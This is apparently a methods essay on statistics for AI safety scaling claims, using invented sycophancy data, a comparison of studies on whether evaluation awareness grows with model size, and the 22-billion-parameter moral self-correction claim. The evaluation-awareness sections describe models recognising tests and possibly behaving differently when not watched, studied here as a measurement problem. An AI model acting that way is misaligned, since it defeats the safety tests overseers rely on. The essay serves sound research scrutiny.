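Suppose six models have 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 400 billion parameters, and their sycophancy scores are flat across the first five.

| Parameters (billions) | Leverage | Sycophantic answers (%) | Residual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 21 | +3.8 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 19 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 19 | −1.2 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 22 | −0.4 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 19 | −3.8 |
| 400 | 0.89 | 35 | +1.7 |

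The largest model creates the whole trend:

| Models | Slope (points per tenfold increase in size) | 95% interval | R² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 6.2 | 2.3 to 10.1 | 0.83 | 0.011 |
| Without the largest | 0.02 | −6.9 to 6.9 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

Looking only for large residuals would miss this, because the 1-billion and 8-billion models both lie further from the line than the largest model does. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) explains that points with high leverage attract the fitted line, which hides the bad ones. Cook's distance reveals the problem. It is about 12 for the largest model, which means that removing that model moves the line to the edge of the 98% confidence region.

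The smallest model in *SycoPhantasy* has even higher leverage, 0.94, because the other five are so close in size. Removing it barely changes the slope, which goes from −11.5 to −12.3 points per tenfold increase in size, and its Cook's distance is only 0.15. But the p-value rises from 0.002 to 0.18, and the 95% interval widens to −34 to 10. The other five models trend in the same direction, but they could not establish the trend on their own. Cook's distance does not reflect this dependence because it measures how far the fitted line moves, not how much precision is lost.

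### Removing one model or one family

In a leave-one-model-out check, the researcher refits the line once without each model and records the slope each time. In the invented data, the slope is between 6.1 and 7.3 when any one of the five smaller models is left out, and 0.02 when the largest is left out. Reporting all six slopes shows readers which model the result depends on.

Removing one model to see whether the result holds is hard to use as a pass-or-fail test when there are few models. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) proposes a way to find small sets of observations whose removal would reverse a study's conclusion, sometimes as little as 0.1% of the sample. In a study of six models, removing even one takes away about 17% of the sample, so some instability is normal. Losing a model also widens the confidence interval, even if the trend is real.

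Removing models one at a time can also miss the influence of a group of extreme models. If a study has two very large models from the same developer, removing either one may barely change the slope because the other remains. The leave-one-family-out check removes all of a family's models together. Suppose the invented models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters belong to family A, and those with 2, 7 and 400 billion belong to family B. The slope is 7.1 without family A and −2.3 without family B. The increase could therefore come from something in family B's training that affects its largest model.

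MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models*, extended leverage to groups of observations. A group's leverage is the sum of its members' leverages, which gives 0.71 for family A and 1.29 for family B. They suggest that a group's leverage is probably high at five times the average but probably not at twice the average. In a study with fewer than five families, no family can reach five times the average, because its leverage can't exceed the total for all families.

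MacKinnon and colleagues also recommend a jackknife standard error, which is based on how much the slope changes when each group is removed in turn. For the two invented families it is 6.0 points, and with only one degree of freedom, the 95% interval would extend 76 points on either side of the estimate. With two families, a researcher can see that a trend depends on one of them but cannot calculate a useful interval for families in general.

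### Robust slopes and shuffled scores

The Theil-Sen slope is the median of the slopes between all pairs of models. Six models make 15 pairs, and the 400-billion-parameter model is in only five of them, so it cannot by itself determine the median. In the invented data, the Theil-Sen slope is 1.2 points per tenfold increase, compared with 6.2 from ordinary regression. An interval based on the ranked pair slopes is too wide to rule out much, running from about −6.6 to 8.2.

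This method tolerates unusual scores in up to about 29% of the points. With six models, that means one, since two unusual models would be in nine of the 15 pairs. The method also gives every pair the same weight, so the comparison between 7 and 8 billion parameters counts as much as the one between 1 and 400 billion, even though its slope of −52 comes from dividing a three-point difference by a tiny gap in size. Some other robust methods give less weight to points with large residuals. They don't help here because the extreme model's residual is small, and Carnegie Mellon University warns that such methods do nothing about excessive leverage.

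A permutation test measures how often chance alone would produce a correlation as strong as the observed one. The researcher keeps the sizes fixed, assigns the scores to them in every possible order and recalculates the correlation each time. Six scores have 720 orders, and 72 of them give a correlation at least as strong, so p = 0.10. The ordinary test gave 0.011 because it assumes normally distributed scatter. The permutation test pairs the highest score with the largest model in one sixth of the orders, and most of those orders produce a strong correlation. The permutation p-value would stay at 0.10 even if the largest model had scored 90%.

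A permutation test can't produce a small p-value with very few models. Four models' scores can be ordered in 24 ways, and if the model sizes are evenly spaced, a perfect line and its mirror image are equally strong, so p can't fall below 2/24, or 0.083. The test also assumes that any model could have received any score, which is doubtful when related models resemble each other. Shuffling scores only within families avoids this problem, but two families of three models allow only 36 orders.

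The leave-one-out slopes show which models or families the estimate depends on, the Theil-Sen slope shows whether most pairs of models are consistent with it, and the permutation test shows how much the p-value depends on assumptions about the scatter. With fewer than ten models, none of these checks can settle whether a trend is real.

### Why the extreme model should usually stay

One objection to a leave-one-out check is that the extreme model is often the most informative one. A claim about scale needs a wide range of scales, and the 400-billion-parameter model provides most of that range. Including it raises Sxx from 0.57 to 4.24, which makes the slope's standard error about 2.7 times smaller for the same scatter. *Econometric applications of high-breakdown robust regression techniques* (2017) calls leverage points that follow the pattern "very valuable" for this reason.

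The five smaller models are also consistent with the steeper line, since the interval for their slope, from −6.9 to 6.9, includes 6.2. Extended to 400 billion parameters, their flat line predicts a score of 20%, with a 95% prediction interval from 4.5% to 35.5%, which just includes the observed 35%. Removing the largest model therefore shows that the evidence for a trend comes from that model, but it does not show that the trend is absent. It also limits the analysis to models between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

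According to a Carnegie Mellon University lecture, deleting a data point is easiest to justify when the point is wrong or belongs to a different population from the one under study. A model could be excluded because a technical fault cut off its answers, but not because its score is inconvenient. An apparent outlier may also mean, according to the lecture, that the researcher has fitted the wrong pattern. These data include no models between 8 and 400 billion parameters, so they could fit a straight line, a gradual curve or a sudden jump.

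When only one model is very large or very small, researchers cannot separate the effect of its size from its other peculiarities. According to *Elliptical Insights* (2013), a leverage point that fits the pattern may add precision or only "an illusion of precision", depending on how much one trusts the regression model and the point itself. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) examined this trade-off using 485 models and predictions of loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Larger models were generally more useful for predicting the target model's loss, but one badly behaved model could produce large errors. Retraining the same architecture from a different random start can change the loss by up to 3.5%, so training several small models is sometimes a better use of resources than training one large one. Safety behaviours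 may well vary more than loss, since developers also shape them in post-training.

The best remedy is a second model of similar size from another family. A second model from the same family would be much weaker evidence. Adding a 400-billion-parameter model from another family to the invented data lowers each large model's leverage to 0.47. If the new model scores 34%, the slope is 6.3 and the p-value falls to 0.001. If it scores 20%, the slope drops to 3.3 and the p-value rises to 0.15. Few developers train models that large, which is partly why a single model such as Google's PaLM 540B could determine a published trend.

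### When a model's size is uncertain

Many of the largest models are closed, and their developers do not disclose parameter counts. Researchers who want to include these models have to guess their sizes, as they did in one study of AI persuasion. The next table keeps all six scores from the invented example and changes only the assumed size of the largest model.

| Assumed size (billions) | Leverage | Slope (points per tenfold increase) | R² | p-value |
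|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.57 | 9.1 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 7.7 | 0.73 | 0.029 |
| 400 | 0.89 | 6.2 | 0.83 | 0.011 |
| 2,000 | 0.93 | 4.9 | 0.88 | 0.005 |

Moving the point to the right makes the slope shallower, because the same rise is spread over a longer distance. The fit also looks better and the p-value falls, so a researcher who overestimates the model's size would report a weaker effect with more confidence. The regression's confidence interval does not account for uncertainty about the model's size, so a study should repeat the fit at the lowest and highest plausible sizes.

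Random errors in the sizes of all the models tend to make the estimated slope too shallow. *Measurement Errors as Bad Leverage Points* (Blankmeyer, 2018) gives the standard result that in large samples the estimate approaches β/(1 + σ_u²/σ_x²), where β is the true slope, σ_u² is the variance of the errors and σ_x² is the variance of the true values. If log sizes have a standard deviation of 0.8 and guesses at size are typically wrong by a factor of two, the estimated slope is about 12% too shallow. The paper shows that some robust estimators can correct for this when only a minority of observations have serious errors, but its simulations used at least 200 observations.

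Guesses about the sizes of closed models are unlikely to be random. Someone who infers size from capability will assign larger sizes to stronger models. If the behaviour under study also varies with capability, these guesses help create the trend.

Even a published size can be ambiguous. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only some of them for each token, the unit of text it processes. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has 117 billion parameters in total but activates about 5.1 billion per token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so its total and active counts are the same. Switching from total to active parameters can therefore move mixture-of-experts models far to the left on the size axis without moving the dense ones.

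In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether the written reasoning of 12 open models is faithful. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When the hint changed the answer, another model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged it. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Young plotted these rates against active parameters, found R² = 0.07, and concluded that training method and model family predict faithfulness better than parameter count does.

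That conclusion depends on the choice of axis. Eleven of the models have known sizes, and the paper's figures for them give very different results on other scales:

| Horizontal axis | R² | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (logarithm) | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Total parameters (logarithm) | 0.55 | 0.009 |
| Accuracy on the questions without hints | 0.44 | 0.025 |

Faithfulness rises by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in total parameters. Replacing only GPT-OSS-120B's total parameter count (117 billion) with its active count (5.1 billion) lowers the slope to 6.8 and R² to 0.21. Under the paper's second method of judging faithfulness, R² is also higher for total parameters (0.49) than for active parameters (0.02).

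The stronger correlation could reflect architecture or training rather than total size, because all five dense models have 32 billion parameters or fewer, while five of the six mixture-of-experts models have more than 100 billion. Several models also share a family. A researcher who tries three axes and reports the best one has a higher chance of a false positive than the p-value implies.

The right axis depends on the hypothesis. Total parameters suit a claim about how much a model can store, and active parameters suit a claim about how much it computes per token. Training compute also reflects the amount of training data, which parameter counts ignore. In one experiment that Choshen and colleagues cite, doubling the training data of models with 400 million parameters reduced their loss by roughly 4%. But developers of closed models often keep training compute secret too.

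A capability index, such as an average of benchmark scores, needs no information from the developer. But it has measurement error, and its correlation with the safety score may be partly built in if the safety test also rewards capability. Release dates are usually public, but they are a proxy for every change in training over the same period. In Young's data, DeepSeek-R1 and the newer DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale have almost the same total size and the same number of active parameters, yet their faithfulness rates are 74.8% and 89.9%. Qwen3.5-27B is smaller than the older QwQ-32B and scores 12 points higher. These differences appear as scatter in a plot against size but would be part of the trend in a plot against release date.

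## A worked case: does evaluation awareness grow with model size?

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It worries safety researchers because a model that recognises a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards. If this ability grows predictably with model size, safety tests will become less trustworthy as models get larger. In September 2025, one group reported such growth. Nine months later, another researcher found no consistent growth, and a decline in one model family. Each study plotted only about ten models, so its result could depend heavily on which families it included.

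### Reading awareness from activations

Both studies look for evaluation awareness inside the model as well as in its answers. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a direction in the space of activations, chosen so that a text's position along it indicates some property of the text.

To build the probe, the researchers use 203 short questions about whether the model is being evaluated. They average the activations for answers that imply a test, do the same for answers that imply deployment (ordinary use), and take the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction. They then score 400 new prompts, some typical of tests and some typical of deployment, by how far each prompt's activations lie along that direction.

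AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt from the other. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly. Each layer has its own probe, and both studies report the result from the best layer for each model.

### The claimed power law

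Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested open models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They concluded that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size across 15 models from four families, and that this law can be used to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. The paper shows a smoothed trend line but gives no exponent or confidence interval.

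It also names only ten models in those four families:

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.27, 1, 4, 12, 27 | 5 |
| Phi-3 | 3.6, 14 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 | 1 |

The other five may be Qwen 2.5 models, which the researchers tested but removed from the main analysis. The paper does not explain the count.

Detecting a trend within a family takes at least two models, and testing whether it follows a power law takes at least three. GPT-OSS-20B's single score also varied substantially with the chat template, the standard formatting placed around a prompt. The within-family evidence therefore comes mainly from Gemma 3, which supplies both models below 3 billion parameters and about 80% of the variation in log size within families. Chaudhary and colleagues describe its largest member, Gemma-3-27B, as an outlier relative to both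 its own family and the others. They suggest that safety training may have suppressed the signal in that model but say they have no direct evidence for this.

The outcome on the vertical axis is |AUROC − 0.5|, the distance from chance in either direction. This folded score treats an AUROC of 0.3 as equal to one of 0.7, because a probe that consistently ranks the groups the wrong way round still separates them. But it hides whether the probe ranks the groups in the same order in different models. If AUROC rose steadily from 0.3 in the smallest model to 0.7 in the largest, the folded score would fall to zero and rise again. The score also cannot exceed 0.5, so a rising power law must break down at some size, which limits its use for forecasting.

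Taking the best layer from each model could also create a trend with model size by itself. Even a meaningless probe will score some distance from 0.5 by chance, and larger models usually have more layers, which gives them more chances to produce a large distance. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, corrected for this using the files that Chaudhary and colleagues released. The correlation between score and log size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561, so layer selection explains little of the reported trend.

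A correlation of 0.600 has a p-value of about 0.02 with 15 independent models and about 0.07 with ten. Noël describes the data as 15 models, but with only the ten named models in the four families, the correlation would fall just short of the usual significance threshold. Neither p-value accounts for some models belonging to the same family or for the decision to remove Qwen.

### Removing the family that did not fit

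Chaudhary and colleagues report that small Qwen models showed "unusually strong awareness", a pattern inconsistent with the other model families. They connect this with earlier reports of contamination, in which a model sees benchmark material during training. Their appendix includes the Qwen results, which the main analysis left out, so other researchers can see that the scores did not rise with model size as hypothesised.

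Chaudhary, Su and colleagues originally planned to look for a trend in the Qwen and Llama families, according to an abstract in their LessWrong post about the study. The published analysis covers four families, but not Qwen, and concludes that the trend generalizes across families. A family's failure to follow the trend is evidence against that conclusion, so it isn't a valid reason to exclude the family.

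Dropping the model family with the lowest slope biases the average slope upward. Suppose evaluation awareness has no general trend with size, and the slopes in five families vary around zero with a standard deviation of s. If a researcher drops the lowest, the average of the other four is expected to be 0.29 × s above zero. The confidence interval will also tend to be too narrow, because it treats the remaining four as a random sample. Both problems arise even if the researcher believes the dropped family is unusual.

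Excluding a contaminated family can still be right. If a Qwen model had memorised the test prompts, a high score might reflect only familiarity with those prompts, not a general ability to recognise tests. The case for exclusion would be strong if Chaudhary and colleagues had shown contamination on this benchmark and applied the same check to every family, but they relied on reports about Qwen from other settings. They also kept Gemma-3-27B, although they note that its best layer, the third, was close to Qwen-2.5-32B's, the second, and that this similarity may point to a shared cause in the two families.

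In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) checked directly for contamination. In one check, Manek gave each model the first 60% of each of 50 benchmark questions and measured how closely its continuation matched the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was between 0.11 and 0.16 for every model, with no clear difference between Qwen and the other families. A model that had memorised the questions should have scored much higher.

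The other check used perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. If the models had memorised the benchmark, its questions should have had lower perplexity than similar ones from elsewhere. Their perplexity was higher for all 11 models, with ratios from 1.18 to 6.31. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Noël notes, the two sets of questions differ in format as well as familiarity. Five of the six Qwen models also had lower ratios than any Gemma or Llama model, which could indicate relatively greater familiarity with the benchmark. But the largest Qwen model had the lowest ratio, while the anomaly that Chaudhary and colleagues wanted to explain was in the small ones.

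Manek's results therefore do not support removing Qwen on the grounds that it memorised this benchmark. Manek acknowledges that they do not rule out more general exposure, such as training on many discussions of AI testing.

### Eleven models without a consistent rise

Manek used the same probe-building questions and the same 400 prompts on 11 models from three families, including the Qwen models that the earlier study had set aside.

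| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Best AUROC, in order of size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.873, 0.694 |

Evaluation awareness in the Qwen family rises, falls and then partly recovers as model size increases. In Gemma 2, it falls with each increase in size. It also falls in Llama 3.2, but Manek draws no conclusion about scale from two models so close in size. Manek concludes that evaluation awareness does not follow a universal power law and that its relation to size differs between families.

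Qwen 2.5 is the only family that both studies tested, and their results for it agree. Neither found the expected rise with model size, and both found strong signals in the late layers of some smaller models. In Qwen-2.5-32B, both found the best probe in the second layer. The disagreement over scale comes from the families they do not share. Gemma 3 and Gemma 2 are different generations with different training, as are Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2.

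Manek reports no overall slope, but the table contains enough information to calculate one. The slopes below give the change in AUROC for each tenfold increase in parameters. The p-values treat the models as independent.

| Models in the fit | Number | Slope | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with one line | 11 | −0.072 | −0.153 to 0.010 | 0.08 |
| All, with a separate level for each family | 11 | −0.053 | −0.145 to 0.039 | 0.21 |
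| Without Gemma 2 | 8 | −0.033 | −0.131 to 0.065 | 0.45 |
| Without Llama 3.2 | 9 | −0.052 | −0.138 to 0.034 | 0.20 |
| Without Qwen 2.5 | 5 | −0.181 | −0.295 to −0.067 | 0.015 |
| Qwen 2.5 only | 6 | −0.008 | −0.095 to 0.080 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 only | 3 | −0.150 | −0.179 to −0.121 | 0.01 |

A single line fitted to all 11 models gives r = −0.55, with an interval that runs from a substantial decline to a very slight rise. When each family has its own intercept, so that only comparisons within families count, the slope is closer to zero. In Qwen, the family with the most models, the slope is almost exactly zero, but its interval still includes changes of 0.08 or more in either direction.

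Leaving out one family at a time gives slopes between −0.03 and −0.18. Without Qwen, the remaining five models in Manek's data show a statistically significant decline, whereas removing Qwen helped produce a rise in the earlier study by Chaudhary and colleagues. A researcher who shared their doubts about Qwen could have published the opposite scaling law from five models.

Gemma 2 also gives a significant result by itself, but only because its three scores fall, by luck, within 0.002 of a straight line. With 200 prompts of each kind, the choice of prompts alone gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.025, so the scatter should be many times larger. The test estimates the uncertainty from the observed scatter with only one degree of freedom, which makes the resulting interval far too narrow.

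The three within-family slopes are −0.008 for Qwen, −0.150 for Gemma and −0.375 for Llama. A claim about families in general has to treat each slope as one observation. The average is then −0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.28. AUROC ranges only from 0.5 at chance to 1 at perfection, so with an interval this wide we can infer almost nothing about the slope to expect in a fourth family. The Llama slope is extreme mainly because it comes from two models that differ in size by a factor of three.

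### One standard for both studies

If the earlier study's correlation of 0.60 comes from ten models, its p-value is 0.07. Manek's correlation of −0.55 from 11 models has a p-value of 0.08. The two correlations are similar in size but opposite in sign, and neither is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. There is little statistical reason to accept one as evidence of a general law and reject the other.

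However, Chaudhary and colleagues make a stronger claim than Manek. They claim a law that holds across model families, which requires consistent slopes in many families. Manek mainly claims that no such law exists, which a few clear exceptions are enough to show. The drop of 0.17 between the smallest and largest Gemma 2 models is more than four times the standard error from the choice of prompts, so chance in that choice can't easily explain it. Qwen 2.5 is a weaker exception because its flat slope has a wide interval.

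We cannot conclude from Manek's data that larger models are generally less aware of being evaluated. Even the decline within Gemma 2 may not be due to size, because the three models also differ in training. For example, Google trained the 2-billion and 9-billion models partly by distillation from a larger model but trained the 27-billion model from scratch. Manek gives architecture, training data and alignment methods as possible reasons for the differences between families.

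Manek's other main finding is that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow. But Noël found that the best layer also moves when the prompts are resampled, across a median of 26% of the model's layers and up to 83%. Several layers score nearly the same, so a small change in the prompts can change which one is best. The best depth may still shift with model size, but the position of a single best layer is too unstable to show it.

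### How the wording of the probe changes the sign

Both studies also used only one set of questions to build their probes. Noël tested how much this matters on four Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. He wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, paired each test description with each ordinary-use description to make 36 combinations, and placed identical tasks inside each. For every combination, he built a probe and correlated the models' scores with log size.

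The correlations ran from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. In one comparison, Noël kept the models, the scored prompts and the description of the test fixed, and changed only the description of ordinary use. The correlation was +0.94 when that description was of an agent partway through a job, and −0.82 when it was of a private everyday chat.

Correlations from four models are normally very unstable, so this range could have been noise. To check, Noël split the scored prompts into two halves and calculated each wording's slope in each half. The slopes agreed closely, with an estimated reliability of 0.87 for the full set, so the sign of the trend for these four models largely reflects the wording. Repeating the procedure on six Qwen 3 models and four OLMo 2 models again produced both positive and negative correlations, although 67% were positive for Qwen 3 and 83% for OLMo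 2.

Testing with a single wording limits a study in much the same way as testing a single model family, and scoring more prompts does not remove the limit. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models would need about nine wordings if the models differ as much as published scores suggest, and more if they differ less.

This also weakens the case for excluding Qwen. If contamination had raised the scores of the small Qwen models, the effect should appear with any wording. In Noël's data, the small models outscored the large ones with only 18 of the 36 wordings. The pattern behind the exclusion may have come from the probe, although this experiment does not prove it.

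Manek's scores are open to doubt too. Noël shuffled the labels used to build the probe, which makes the probe meaningless, and measured how well it still separated the prompts. Across four Qwen models and two prompt formats, these meaningless probes reached between 70% and 116% of Manek's published distances from chance. The 7-billion-parameter model's distance of 0.190 was below the meaningless probes' average under both formats. The dip in Manek's Qwen results occurs at that model, so even the non-monotonic shape may be partly noise.

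The two groups of prompts are also easy to separate without any concept of testing, because the test prompts are mostly multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are requests from users. Noël found that a classifier that only counts words reaches an AUROC of 0.993. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) addresses this by crossing format with purpose, so that some tests look like casual chat and some ordinary requests look like benchmarks. Without such a control, a rise or fall in measured evaluation awareness with model size could simply mean that the models represent multiple-choice formatting differently.

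### Asking the models directly

Researchers can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from an evaluation. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* with 37 open models from seven families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. It falls by the same amount in the single line through Manek's probe scores. The best model reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

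Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, often made more difference than size. Within families, it raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while the fitted rise over the whole range of sizes is about 0.13. The 37 results are not independent, because they include base and tuned versions of the same model and runs of the same Qwen 3 model with and without extended reasoning. When Nayan and colleagues separated format from purpose, the best AUROC fell to 0.622 and several previously strong models dropped to about chance.

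Training can also change evaluation awareness while model size stays fixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compared early and late versions of one OpenAI model from a single training run. The measured rate rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Manek's models gave mixed results when asked directly. Accuracy in Qwen 2.5 rose by about 0.05 for each tenfold increase in size, but six models are too few to distinguish that slope from zero. In Gemma 2, accuracy fell from 0.770 to 0.507. The data from Nayan and colleagues are better evidence on this question because they cover more model families, and they suggest that the ability to recognise evaluations when asked rises modestly with size. Recognising an evaluation when asked is a different outcome from a probe separating activations, and a shallow average slope is a much weaker finding than a predictable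 power law. Researchers still cite the earlier result without these qualifications. For example, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026) cites Chaudhary and colleagues for the statement that the ability "grows with model size".

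## Threshold or smooth curve

A behaviour can change gradually with scale or all at once. Tests on small models help predict what larger ones will do if a dangerous ability grows smoothly, but they may give no warning if it appears only above some size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that extrapolating from small models cannot predict it. To support such a claim, a threshold fit (a curve with a jump or a change of slope at some scale) has to beat a smooth curve on the same data. A handful of models rarely provides enough evidence to choose between the two.

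### The price of extra parameters

Five curves cover most claims about scale. In the table, x is the logarithm of a model's size S, and y is the outcome. The threshold is at x = c, where the curve jumps or changes slope by d. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, rises from a floor L to a ceiling U with steepness g.

| Curve | Equation | Parameters | Small-sample correction | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
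| Straight line | y = a + bx | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Power law | y = a × S^α | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Step | y = a below c, a + d above c | 3 | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| Broken line | y = a + bx + d × max(0, x − c) | 4 | 30 | 40 |
| Sigmoid | y = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−g(x − c))) | 4 | 30 | 40 |

A broken line never fits worse than a straight one, because setting d to zero makes it straight. A fair comparison therefore has to charge for the extra parameters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) does this with the formula n × ln(RSS/n) + 2k, where n is the number of models and RSS is the sum of the squared residuals. The count k includes the curve's parameters and one more for the variance of the scatter, and the curve with the lowest total wins. The charge of 2k is too low in small samples, so a corrected version, AICc, adds

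2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1).

With eight models, the correction is 2 × 3 × 4 / 4 = 6 for a straight line and 2 × 5 × 6 / 2 = 30 for a broken line with a free breakpoint, which brings the total penalties to 12 and 40. The broken line therefore scores better only if its RSS is less than about 1/33 of the straight line's, since e^(28/8) is about 33. A step's RSS has to be less than a third of the straight line's. With 20 models, the broken line's RSS would need to be only 29% lower than the straight line's. With six models, the broken line's correction is undefined because its denominator is zero.

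AICc will therefore choose the straight line in nearly every study of eight models, even if a real break exists. This choice shows that there are too few data to support a more complicated curve, so it is only weak evidence that the true relationship is smooth. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common alternative, uses a penalty of k × ln(n) and would accept the broken line if it reduced the leftover variation by 41%. That is lenient, because two meaningless extra parameters remove about a third of that variation on average. When two standard criteria disagree this much, a study should report both.

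A sigmoid has fewer parameters to estimate if the researcher knows its floor and ceiling in advance. On a four-option test, for example, a model that guesses scores 25% and a perfect one scores 100%. The researcher then estimates only the midpoint and steepness, which is as many parameters as a straight line has, and the curve never predicts an impossible score. Researchers usually fit power laws to the logarithm of the outcome, and the resulting AICc is not comparable with one calculated from the outcome itself unless they convert it first.

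### A breakpoint chosen from the data

Many researchers test for a break with an F-test, which works if they chose the breakpoint before seeing the scores. The broken line then has one more parameter than the straight line, and with eight models F must exceed 6.6 for significance at the 5% level. But usually the researcher or the software tries many breakpoints and keeps the one that fits best. The resulting F is the largest of many, so it will exceed 6.6 far more often than 5% of the time even when there is no break.

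If size has no effect and eight models' scores fall in random order, the chance that the four largest models have the four highest scores is 1 in 70, or 1.4%. But if the researcher can choose any dividing line that leaves at least two models on each side, the chance of a perfect separation rises to 9.6%.

The statistician R. B. Davies described the underlying problem in 1977. The usual theory assumes that every parameter has a definite value under the null hypothesis (the hypothesis of no break). If the true relation is a straight line, d is zero and every breakpoint c gives the same line, so c has no definite value. The F statistic then does not follow the standard F distribution.

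Simulation gives a usable p-value. The researcher fits a straight line to the real data, then generates several thousand artificial data sets by adding random scatter to that line at the same model sizes. The amount of scatter is estimated from the real data. The researcher searches each artificial data set for a breakpoint the same way as in the real data and records the largest F. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets whose largest F is at least as large as the one from the real data. If the study includes several models per family, the simulation should also give each family its own random shift.

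A gently bending curve also departs from a straight line, so rejecting the line does not establish a threshold. Showing a sudden change requires rejecting a plausible smooth curve, which for a percentage is often a sigmoid. The simulation can use that curve, rather than the line, as the null hypothesis.

### Gaps between model sizes

Suppose a study tests models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters and finds that they deceive a user in 10%, 12% and 40% of cases. A step from 11% to 40% fits equally well with its threshold at 8, 20 or 69 billion parameters, because the study tested no model between 7 and 70 billion. For an untested 30-billion-parameter model, the step predicts 40% if the threshold is below 30 billion and 11% if it is above. A straight line fitted against the logarithm of parameter count predicts about 30%.

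If there is a threshold, the data show only that it lies between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Researchers often say instead that a behaviour "emerges at" the smallest size that showed it, which here would be 70 billion. Testing a model near 22 billion, the middle of the gap on a logarithmic scale, would narrow the range from tenfold to about threefold, and one more model would narrow it to less than twofold. The new models would have to come from the same family, and few families offer sizes that close together.

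### Moral self-correction at 22 billion parameters

A well-known threshold claim in AI safety concerns moral self-correction, a model's ability to avoid biased or harmful answers when asked to. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) reported that this ability emerges at 22 billion parameters. They tested eight Anthropic models with 0.81, 1.6, 3.5, 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters, all trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a post-training method that rewards answers people prefer.

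The researchers compared answers to plain questions with answers to the same questions plus an instruction to avoid bias. In a third condition, they also had the model reason about how to follow the instruction. One test, BBQ, contains questions such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, without enough information to tell. Winogender measures whether the pronouns a model predicts for an occupation follow the share of women in it. The third test uses questions about whether a law professor should admit a student to a class, and changes only the student's race.

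| Test | Result without the instruction | Smallest size at which the instruction helped or changed the result (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Bias near 0 until 22 billion, then up to about 0.20 | 22 |
| Winogender | Correlation with real employment about 0.6 at every size | 22 |
| Admissions | No gap below 52 billion, then 15 points against Black students | 52 |

The admissions results don't match the 22-billion-parameter threshold, although the paper's conclusion includes them under it. On both BBQ and admissions, the smaller models also showed almost no bias, so the instruction had little to remove, and these tests can't distinguish a threshold for self-correction from a threshold for bias. Winogender gives better evidence because models of every size had a bias to correct, and only those with at least 22 billion parameters corrected it.

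In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, the change could have come anywhere between 13 and 22 billion parameters. Only three models lie at or above the supposed threshold, and the researchers used one training run per size. In their main results, they describe the change from plots and do not compare a threshold with a smooth curve. With eight models, a broken line would have to remove 97% of the variation left by a straight line for AICc to favor it.

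Ganguli and colleagues cite earlier work in which smaller models showed a related ability, recognising bias in their own text. Accuracy rose with size, up to 1.5 billion parameters for GPT-2 and 11 billion for T5. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) is a more direct challenge. It used Winogender and parts of BBQ to test seven models: two versions of GPT-2 (0.355 and 0.774 billion parameters), OLMo (1 billion), Phi-3 (3.8 billion) and Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion). Every model from Phi-3 upwards became fairer when told to avoid stereotypes, while OLMo got worse and the GPT-2 models couldn't produce answers in the required format.

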